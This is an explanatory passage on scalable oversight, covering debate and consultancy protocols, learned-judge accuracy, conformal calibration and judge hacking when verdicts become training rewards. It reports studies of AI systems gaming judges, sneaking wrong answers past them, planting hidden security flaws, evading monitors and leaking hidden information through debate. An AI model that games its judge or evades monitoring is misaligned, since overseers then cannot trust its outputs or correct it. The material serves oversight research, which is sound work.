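# Judging disputes between AI agents stronger than the judge: learned judges and protocols with proven guarantees

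## A weak judge, strong agents and two ways to make a verdict reliable

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people, or models they trust, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Much of it concerns disputes in which two AI systems give different answers to a question and a judge who could not have answered it alone must choose between them. The question might be whether a long proof contains an error or whether a company's accounts add up. A person may act on the ruling, or a developer may use it as a reward in training. A wrong ruling does more lasting harm when it is used in training, because it trains the system towards the wrong answer.

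The *agents* are the AI systems whose claims the judge assesses. The *judge* is the weaker party, human or machine, that gives the verdict. An agent is *opaque* when nobody can tell whether it is lying by inspecting its internal computation, so the judge has only its words and actions to go on. Opacity is already a concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers pushed it to try.

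Researchers have two ways to make a verdict trustworthy when the agents are stronger than the judge. The statistical way is to train or select a judge and measure how often it is right. The procedural way is to write rules for the dispute and prove that under them a false claim loses to an honest opponent, regardless of how the agents work internally.

### The proposal of 2018

Both approaches go back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper by three researchers then at OpenAI. It sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a system can learn them by imitation. For other tasks, a person can only judge the result. They may be unable to make a robot do a backflip, for example, but can still recognise a good one. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice.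 A second system could point them out, but the person may find its criticism just as hard to assess, and the reply to that criticism too. If the systems keep responding to each other, the exchange becomes a debate. Christiano had already been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and Irving described debate as a variant of that scheme in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

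In the game, both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not hear every consideration for and against Bali, but each debater picks the line of argument most damaging to the other, so one short exchange between strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they could have had. Irving and colleagues compared this to an amateur watching two Go professionals play a single game. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the winner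 is probably the better player.

The proposal rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered it an empirical question whether this holds in a given setting, and did not offer it as a general truth about arguments.

The procedural line of work began with the paper's theoretical half, which replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm and used complexity theory to prove which questions perfectly played debates could then settle. The statistical line began because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues suggested training models to predict the human verdict, letting those models judge most debates, and checking them by showing some of the same debates to people. Such a model is a *learned judge*, and its reliability is known only from measurements of its accuracy. Neither half of the paper restricts how the agents work internally, a deliberate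 choice because developers would have little reason to adopt a safe method that made their systems weaker than unsafe ones.

### Debate, consultancy and voting

A *protocol* is the set of rules that determine who speaks in a dispute, what each agent may claim, what the judge checks and how the judge reaches a verdict. *Debate* is a protocol in which one agent defends a claim, another attacks it and the judge decides.

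The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually refers to a scheme in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds, and then take a majority vote (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025, *Debate or Vote*). There is no judge, and the agents have no incentive to attack one another's answers. On seven benchmarks, five copies of a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) averaged 76.9% when they voted without discussion and 73.8% in the best discussion scheme, against 72.1% for a single copy. Choi and colleagues also proved, for an idealised model of how the agents update, that discussion leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round. This result matters for voting schemes, but it does not carry over to judged debate, where the agents have opposed incentives and a third party rules on what they say.

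To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues before the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let the judge question the consultant, and also added a baseline in which the judge answers without help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, think that forcing an agent to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak. Their consultant defends the answer it produced itself, so a judge who always believed it would be right as often as the consultant is. A ten-point gain over consultancy therefore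 means something different depending on which kind of consultant was used.

### A disputed ledger

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries. Alice says it is 418,250 and Bob says it is 418,256. The judge doesn't have time to add up the whole ledger, but can read an entry and add two numbers.

Under the procedural answer, each agent states one subtotal for the first 512 entries and another for the last 512. The judge checks that each agent's subtotals add up to that agent's claimed total, and an agent whose figures do not add up loses immediately. Because the totals differ, the agents must disagree on at least one half. The dispute moves to that half, or to the earlier one if they disagree on both. The agents then state subtotals for the two blocks of 256 entries within it, and the process repeats. After ten halvings, one entry remains, for which Alice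 and Bob state different values. The judge reads it, and any agent that misstated it loses. In total, the judge has done twenty additions and read one entry. A ledger of a million entries would take only ten more halvings.

The example adapts one from Irving and colleagues, in which debaters dispute how many prime numbers lie below a very large bound. In their version, only Alice states counts, Bob points to the half of the range where she is lying, and the judge finally tests one number for primality. In *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022), a paper on blockchains, both sides give their version of both halves, as with the ledger, and the verifier continues into the first half on which they disagree.

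If Alice is honest and adds correctly, her subtotals are true at every level, so the value she states for the last entry matches the ledger. Bob's total is six too high. He can put the surplus in either half or spread it over both with errors that partly cancel, but he cannot remove it, because his figures must add up. At every level, at least one block therefore has a wrong subtotal, and the dispute moves to such a block. This argument does not depend on Bob's training, intelligence or intentions.

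*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the general definition. A protocol specifies an honest strategy for the defender of a claim, an honest strategy for the attacker, and a procedure for the judge. It has *completeness* c if, whenever the claim is true and the defender plays honestly, the judge accepts with probability at least c against every strategy of the attacker. It has *soundness* s if, whenever the claim is false and the attacker plays honestly, the judge accepts with probability at most s against every strategy of the defender. Both bounds must hold even against strategies with unlimited computing time. Because c must be above one half and s below it, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as one likes. In the ledger example, c is 1 and s is 0. A theorem that establishes these bounds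 for a protocol is a *protocol guarantee*.

The guarantee holds only if one agent plays the honest strategy and the judge reads the last entry correctly. If both agents give false totals, the one that the last entry does not expose wins. Theorists build in the second premise by giving the judge a *human-judgement oracle*, a source assumed to answer any simple question correctly.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce agents that play honestly, only that honesty wins. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, conceded that there was no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play. The theorem covers only the verdict, not what else an agent communicates during the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studied a protocol in which an agent reports probabilities and small inaccuracies go unpunished.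 By altering each report slightly, the agent can win the debate and still convey information about a question the judge never asked. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The same dispute can also be handled statistically. A developer collects past ledger disputes whose outcomes were later established, trains a model to predict from the exchange which agent was right, and tests it on 1,000 disputes held out of training. The model gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95% with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The developer didn't need a way to split the question in half, which is an advantage for questions such as whether a research plan is promising, where there are no entries to add up.

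"This judge is 95% accurate" means that about one verdict in twenty will be wrong across disputes drawn from the same distribution as the test sample. It doesn't guarantee any single verdict, so one wrong verdict, or thirty, would not refute it. A fresh sample of 1,000 disputes from the same source with only 900 correct verdicts would. "A false total loses" applies to every ledger and every strategy open to the liar, provided that the opponent is honest and the judge reads correctly. A single false total that beat an honest opponent would refute it. Since the proof is valid, this could happen only if a premise failed, because either Alice added wrongly or the judge misread.

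Some theorems combine the two. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that an earlier protocol is sound only on average over a distribution of questions, while their own covers each question separately. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, go further and use random sampling inside a protocol. Their judge must pick the more accurate of two opaque prediction models in a field where establishing the truth about any one case takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Working alone, the judge would run experiments on randomly drawn cases and choose the model with fewer errors. It would need on the order of 10,000 experiments to get within one percentage point. With two competing agents, one of them honest, the judge still draws the cases at random but lets the agents report the results. If the reports differ, the judge runs one experiment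 on a disputed case and accepts all the remaining reports of the agent that was right about it. The verdict is still subject to sampling error, but the cheating agent cannot add to it.

### What selection does to each claim

A test sample contains disputes as they happened to arise. Once agents gain something by winning, they have a reason to search for arguments the judge will accept, and the disputes change. Suppose the 95% judge accepts one false total in twenty, depending on how the agent argues for it, and Bob can try draft arguments on a copy of the judge before the dispute. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, fourteen give him a better than even chance of finding one that works, and fifty give him a 92% chance. The judge is still 95% accurate on the old sample, but that figure no longer describes its accuracy on the disputes it now decides.

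Irving and colleagues tested a small instance of this in 2018. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. With this network as the judge, two players who could see the whole image then argued for different digits by revealing pixels in turn. The honest player won 88.9% of these games, even though the experimenters counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player's share fell to 74.4%. The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, where the judge was easier to fool because a 5 passes easily for an 8 and a 4 for a 9.

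Training does the same search on a much larger scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge as the reward. With no opponent, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. This is called *judge hacking*. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a bad answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it rewards flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward.

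Accuracy measured with one judge also may not carry over to another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experiment with 507 human participants, debate helped people correct mistaken prior beliefs, but in most settings it gave weaker language models no comparable gain and sometimes made them less accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends auditing both the critic and the judge again before using debate to label a new kind of case. This seems right, although an audit done before training starts cannot sample the arguments that training will later produce.

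A protocol with a valid proof can still give the wrong verdict every time, even if its judge rarely errs. Suppose the judge in the ledger example reads 99.9% of entries correctly but misreads entry 613, a badly written 71, as 77. Bob, who knows this, claims a total that is six too high and gives true subtotals for every block except those that contain entry 613. The dispute can only move to blocks on which the agents differ, so it ends at that entry. Alice says 71, Bob says 77, the judge reads 77, and Alice loses despite being honest. Repeated halving means the judge has to read only one entry, but it also lets Bob choose which one. The judge's average error rate is therefore the wrong number to use in the theorem. The verdict's reliability depends on whether there is any question the judge gets wrong, whether a dishonest agent can find it, and whether the rules let the agent steer the dispute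 there.

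## How accurately learned judges decide disputes

In most experiments, a learned judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge. It receives the question, the disputed answer and whatever the agents have said about it, and returns a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers can also train a model specially for the job. Either way, they measure the judge's reliability by counting its mistakes on cases they can already settle.

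### Counting the mistakes

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, which can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it is 70% accurate. A second judge accepts 665 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84.5%, but it accepts 40% of the wrong answers.

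*Macro-F1* exposes this. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The same calculation for "incorrect" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. The second judge gets 0.90 and 0.70, so its macro-F1 is 0.80.

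Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to agree with whoever is arguing, and judges with that habit get high accuracy whenever the agent is usually right. But as a reader pointed out in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, macro-F1 is higher for judges whose verdicts are evenly divided, even if they are guessing. When half the answers are right, a judge that tosses a fair coin scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% of answers at random scores about 0.40. Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, avoids this problem because it is zero on average for any judge that guesses.

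### What the errors look like

Learned judges make mistakes even when they can see the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen small language models as judges of solutions to problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Two models wrote the solutions, and one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was also a judge. Each judge saw the reference answer next to the solution, but a judge of a real dispute between stronger agents would not have one. The best judge, Phi-4, judged 89.55% of 64,824 solutions correctly. It scored between 92% and 98% on the mathematics sets but under 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

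When the three best judges made errors, 60% to 65% of those errors were accepting a wrong answer. That share understates their bias toward accepting if most of the solutions were right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 solutions were right and a judge made 100 errors, 62 of them accepting a wrong solution. It would have rejected fewer than 5% of the right solutions but accepted 31% of the 200 wrong ones, which is the rate that matters to a dishonest agent.

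Reasoning at length can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smaller models, judged 96% of solutions correctly on one mathematics set when it had to answer in a word, but only 85.5% when it could reason at length first. Laddha and colleagues found the extra errors mostly in solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the steps and accepted the conclusion. On a test of pronoun resolution, by contrast, reasoning raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-4B, from 71% to nearly 95%. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always make a judge more accurate, and it is particularly risky in a dispute, where each agent supplies a chain of plausible steps for the judge to follow.

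Elasky and colleagues list three further biases that Zheng and colleagues identified in 2023. Judges favour an answer because of its place in the order (position bias), because it is long (verbosity bias) or because they wrote it themselves (self-enhancement bias). Randomising the order of the answers averages out position bias, but the other two need separate checks.

Instructions also affect accuracy, at least for weak judges. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 87% to 77% because it began to accept wrong answers with reasonable-looking working. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, when it gave one-word answers, varied by less than a tenth of a point across six such instructions. That is reassuring for those six instructions, but much weaker evidence that the judge would resist an agent that can try thousands of phrasings and keep whatever works.

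The best panel of three judges in the study was wrong in 10.4% of cases, almost exactly as often as Phi-4 alone, because the strongest judges mostly fail on the same cases. If three judges each erred on 10% of cases independently, a majority of them would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Letting judges discuss a case before voting made their verdicts slightly less accurate. In one group, when the judges initially disagreed, a judge that had been right changed its verdict in 35–40% of cases.

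### Conformal calibration

A measured error rate is only an estimate. *Conformal calibration*, a statistical technique, turns past measurements into a guarantee about the next case, probably the strongest guarantee the statistical approach can offer.

In the ledger dispute, suppose the judge scores each claimed total by how believable it seems. The developer collects 999 false totals from past disputes and ranks them from lowest to highest score. The judge then accepts a total only if it scores above the 950th. If the next false total comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the judge accepts it only if it lands in the top 50. The probability that the judge accepts it is therefore at most 5%.

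The 5% limit holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge would meet it by rejecting nearly all the true totals too. The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the 1,000 false totals are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so nothing distinguishes the newest one. An agent that tailors its claim to the judge breaks this condition. If Bob again tests drafts on a copy of the judge and submits only the one that scores highest, the 5% limit no longer holds. The developer can recalibrate on totals that Bob has already submitted, but Bob can then search again against the new threshold.

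A newer form of the technique does not assume exchangeability. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) consider an agent that proposes several actions at each step, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score all the actions. The system picks the action whose value to the agent is highest after subtracting a penalty weighted by a number λ. The penalty grows with the difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the default. After each step somebody observes whether the chosen action did harm (a loss of 1) or not (a loss of 0), and λ changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as nineteen harmless ones lower it.

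The proof takes a few lines. Adding up all the changes to λ over n steps shows that the average loss equals α plus (final λ − initial λ)/(ηn). Once λ passes some threshold, the penalty outweighs any benefit and the system always picks the safe default, which does no harm, so λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed that threshold by more than η. The average loss is then at most

α + ((threshold − initial λ)/η + 1)/n,

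and the second term vanishes as n grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen. Overman and Bayati tested it on 300 programming tasks in which the agent had a secret instruction, half the time, to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. With targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the system let through flawed code in 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of tasks. Safety had a price: at the 5% target the agent solved 14.3% of the tasks, against 29.0% with no oversight.

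The guarantee depends on somebody observing the true loss after each step. Overman and Bayati could do so because they knew which solutions carried a planted flaw. When the agents are stronger than everyone who might check them, the only available record of the loss may be the judge's own verdict. The bound still holds if that record is delayed or contains random errors that average out to zero. But errors that lean in one direction can push the true rate of harm above the target by as much as the size of the error. A judge inclined to accept wrong answers makes this kind of error, so the controller counts too few failures and becomes less strict. Even with perfect records, the theorem limits only a long-run average, so it offers little protection against a single rare catastrophe.

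### Adding an opponent

Early tests of debate with language models gave the debaters information the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a reading-comprehension test in which only the debaters could see the passage. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues recount that this advantage weakens in such tests when the judge can also see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from debaters quoting evidence. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and in some cases the judge did better without help.

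The second kind of experiment is closer to the problem of judging a more capable agent, since a judge can have all the evidence and still be unable to evaluate it. Elasky and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic, played by the same model, then decided whether to agree with the solution, and both argued for their positions over two rounds. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition there was no critic. In two simpler versions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement, without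 rebuttals.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, followed by the judge's macro-F1 in each condition.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | Opening critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
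| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the last two. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did better in consultancy when given a simpler prompt, and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more dependable estimate. They did not repeat this check on the puzzles.

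Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false negatives stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant to match the computation used in debate supplied more advocacy, but the judge still did better with debate.

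The choice of metric alone doesn't explain the measured gains. For the larger Qwen pairing, random judges that accepted answers as often as the real ones did would have put debate only one point ahead, but the actual difference was fourteen points. In plain accuracy, the gains in the three pairings were 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points, smaller than in macro-F1 but still clearly above zero.

The rebuttals did not measurably help. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. This is awkward for the original case for debate, which relied on each side answering the other until the liar ran out of replies. The set-up may explain the result, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so neither agent had to defend a falsehood. The reader who objected to macro-F1 also thought the arrangement was closer to an elaborate grading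 procedure than to adversarial debate, and the paper acknowledges that it is not adversarial. The experiment tested whether one honest attempt at criticism helps a weaker judge, and found that it often does.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The first is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them didn't predict a gain, because this was true of every model, including those in the pairings that gained nothing. The judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict the outcome either. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight by itself, yet reached the highest score in the table.

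The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to verify. In the three pairings that gained, 78–100% of the transcripts of correct verdicts showed signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself, whatever the format. In the other two, these signs became less common once a critic appeared. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked in 67–82% of such transcripts under consultancy but only 16–31% under debate, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

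Even the good judges may not have been verifying much. They matched the critic's macro-F1 to within three points, so they would have done about as well by copying its verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the recall of the judge in the larger Qwen pairing was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is because the cases the critic gets wrong are probably harder, but the paper also suggests that the judge was rubber-stamping. A judge can write out a derivation and still adopt the critic's verdict. This did little harm here because the critic was honest and its mistakes were mostly failures to notice an error. If the critic had a reason to mislead, the judge's tendency to agree with it could lead the judge to accept false verdicts.

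Five pairings are too few to establish either condition. Both conditions fail in the same two pairings, so the data can't show which one matters, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. A follow-up added three pairings on mathematics problems and found gains in two of them, making five out of eight in all. In one of those two, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.682 in consultancy and 0.746 in debate, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Consultancy had made the judge worse, and debate brought it roughly back to its starting level. Comparing debate only with consultancy would make this result look like a success for debate.

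The judge and critic in every pairing also came from the same developer, so they may miss the same errors. A critic from another developer might find errors that these critics missed, or it might write objections that are harder for the judge to follow.

### Letting the agents settle it

If a weak judge copies a stronger agent anyway, it might be better to let the agents try to agree first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. In each round, both agents identify the premise or step that their disagreement depends on, then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives a verdict.

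With no help, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 19.6% of the time on average. They reached 49.2% after a free-form debate in which each agent had to defend its first answer, 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both agents, and 62.1% after collaborative resolution. One of the two original answers was always correct, so choosing between them at random would have given 50%. For these judges, free-form debate was therefore no more accurate than chance, and less accurate than independent arguments.

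Collaboration is less of a solution for weak judges than one might infer from the 62.1%. The agents ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the agents effectively decided the verdict. Accuracy therefore depended on which agents were used. The judges averaged 67.6% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, slightly better than Kimi K2 alone, but only 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, against 64.4% for Claude alone. GPT-4o often abandoned correct answers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the agents broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that dishonest agents would defeat both their method and debate. A judge like GPT-4o-mini would almost always accept a lie that both agents agreed on.

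In tests that varied the judge but kept GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents, collaboration beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges and lost by 3.7% and 2.8% for the two stronger groups. This fits the pattern in Elasky and colleagues' results. A judge needs a certain amount of ability to benefit from an argument between two others, and below that level it does better to defer.

### Widening the gap

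*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the outcome changes as the difference in ability between overseer and overseen grows, whereas the experiments above compare only a handful of pairings. Many language models played games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to maintain it. The study rated them with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below the opponent is expected to win one game in eleven. Each model received one rating for evading and another for overseeing, and the study compared both with the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, as a rough measure of general ability.

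In Engels and colleagues' debate game, the judge was the overseer and the two debaters were the side being overseen. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Two other question sets gave similar results, while on a fourth neither side's rating changed much with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that progress in AI would favour the judge. However, they did not train the debaters against the judge, and they assume that the debaters will oppose each other rather than collude.

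A weak overseer might also work in stages. It could check a slightly stronger model, which, once trusted, would check a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Five stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed 59% of the time. Smaller steps make each stage safer, but more stages are needed, and Engels and colleagues looked for the best compromise. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in detecting sabotaged code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The chances were lower still for stronger targets. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American regulators require the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 a year.

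### Agents stronger than those tested

Every accuracy figure in these experiments comes from questions that people could already settle by running a program against tests, comparing a grid with the solution or consulting an expert's answer key. For such questions, the figures support fairly narrow claims about a particular judge, agent, prompt and type of problem, since rewording one prompt halved the measured benefit of debate. They also support adding one round of criticism where a critic is demonstrably better than the judge at spotting errors, because it takes little compute and reduces the more harmful kind of mistake.

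Applying these figures to a stronger agent also assumes that its arguments will mislead the judge no more often than those of the agents tested. The flat line that Engels and colleagues found for debaters is some evidence for this, but those models were not trained to persuade the judge. Human judges need separate measurements because people and models respond to debate differently. Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit that compares critic and judge on the kind of case at hand. This requires cases with known answers, which become scarce as agents move beyond what their developers can check.

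Developers can create test cases by instructing a strong agent to hide a flaw in its work. They then know the flaw is there, even if they couldn't have found it themselves, and can count how often the judge misses it. Overman and Bayati's programming tasks worked this way, as did the sabotage game of Engels and colleagues, where an automatic test confirmed that each hidden flaw worked. In that game, more capable models produced working flaws more often, but their flaws were no better hidden from the overseer. A judge that misses many planted flaws is unfit for use. But many of the flaws in that game would have been obvious to a person, and an agent may hide a flaw less carefully on request than for its own reasons, so a judge that catches every planted flaw could still miss others.

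## What happens when the verdict becomes a training reward

For many tasks, developers have little choice but to train a model on the verdicts of an imperfect judge. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code will be easy to maintain. An agent's attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read before the next attempt. For these reasons, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect developers to train the next generation of models on the verdicts of the current one.

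### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) is training in which a model's verdict is the reward. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several answers to a task. A separate model, the judge, reads each answer and returns a verdict, which the training software converts into a number, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The software adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The cycle repeats with new tasks for hundreds or thousands of steps. The judge is usually *frozen*, meaning its own parameters don't change during training.

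The true answer plays no part in this cycle, so the policy learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, 79% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% contain a kind of mistake that the judge almost never notices. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the ordinary mistakes and 99% of the unnoticed kind, so it is 93% accurate overall. Suppose each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. After three rounds, the ordinary mistakes have almost disappeared and 94% of answers are correct. But the judge accepts the unnoticed mistake more often than a correct answer, so that mistake keeps becoming more common. After fifty rounds, the judge accepts 98% of the answers, but only 15% are correct. Its accuracy has fallen from 93% to 14%, although the judge has not changed.

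Real training algorithms are more complicated, but accuracy often still rises and then falls. Kenton and colleagues report that every policy they trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge. They suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

Judge hacking also carries over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, a policy that learned from verified answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was smaller for a policy that learned from the judge. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with certain questions. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect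 the policy's behaviour on many others.

### Which errors training finds

A mistake that the judge would accept does no harm in training if the policy never makes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the policy produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it, and call the product *exposure*. A developer can measure both rates in advance. If a policy writes 256 answers per training step, and 2% of them are of this kind, and the judge accepts 60% of those, training rewards about three such answers per step.

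Lyu and colleagues trained a small model in 36 main runs against seven judges, and the model learned to exploit the judge in twelve. In all twelve, the first kind of bad answer to spread was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was it also the kind the judge accepted most often. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one (97.9%) in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one (93.3%) in one of three. This exploitation occurred even though these judges could compare each answer with the correct one.

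The policy exploited judges only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. The algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with others the policy wrote for the same problem. In a group of eight, an accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The weight is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only that answer, but about 0.5 if it accepts six of the eight. When the policy cannot solve a problem, a wrong answer that gets past the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it has a large effect on training. Hard problems are also the ones for which developers most need a judge's help.

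Lyu and colleagues had to plant the bad answers in an earlier stage of training, because the original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. In control runs without planted answers, the policy did not exploit any flaw within 300 steps. The results are therefore better evidence about which flaw a policy will exploit first than about how soon a model would find one unaided. In four further runs, they blocked one kind of bad answer by rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and each time the policy exploited another kind.

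Training on a judge's verdicts can produce wrong answers that look ordinary. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), such training raised the share of answers the judge accepted on a grade-school mathematics test from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. For one of the models, a frozen copy of the judge accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 93% after it. Rewarding matches with the correct answer instead raised accuracy by about three points and barely changed the judge's acceptance rate. The experiment restricted the models' reasoning, which probably explains the low initial accuracy.

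### Better judges

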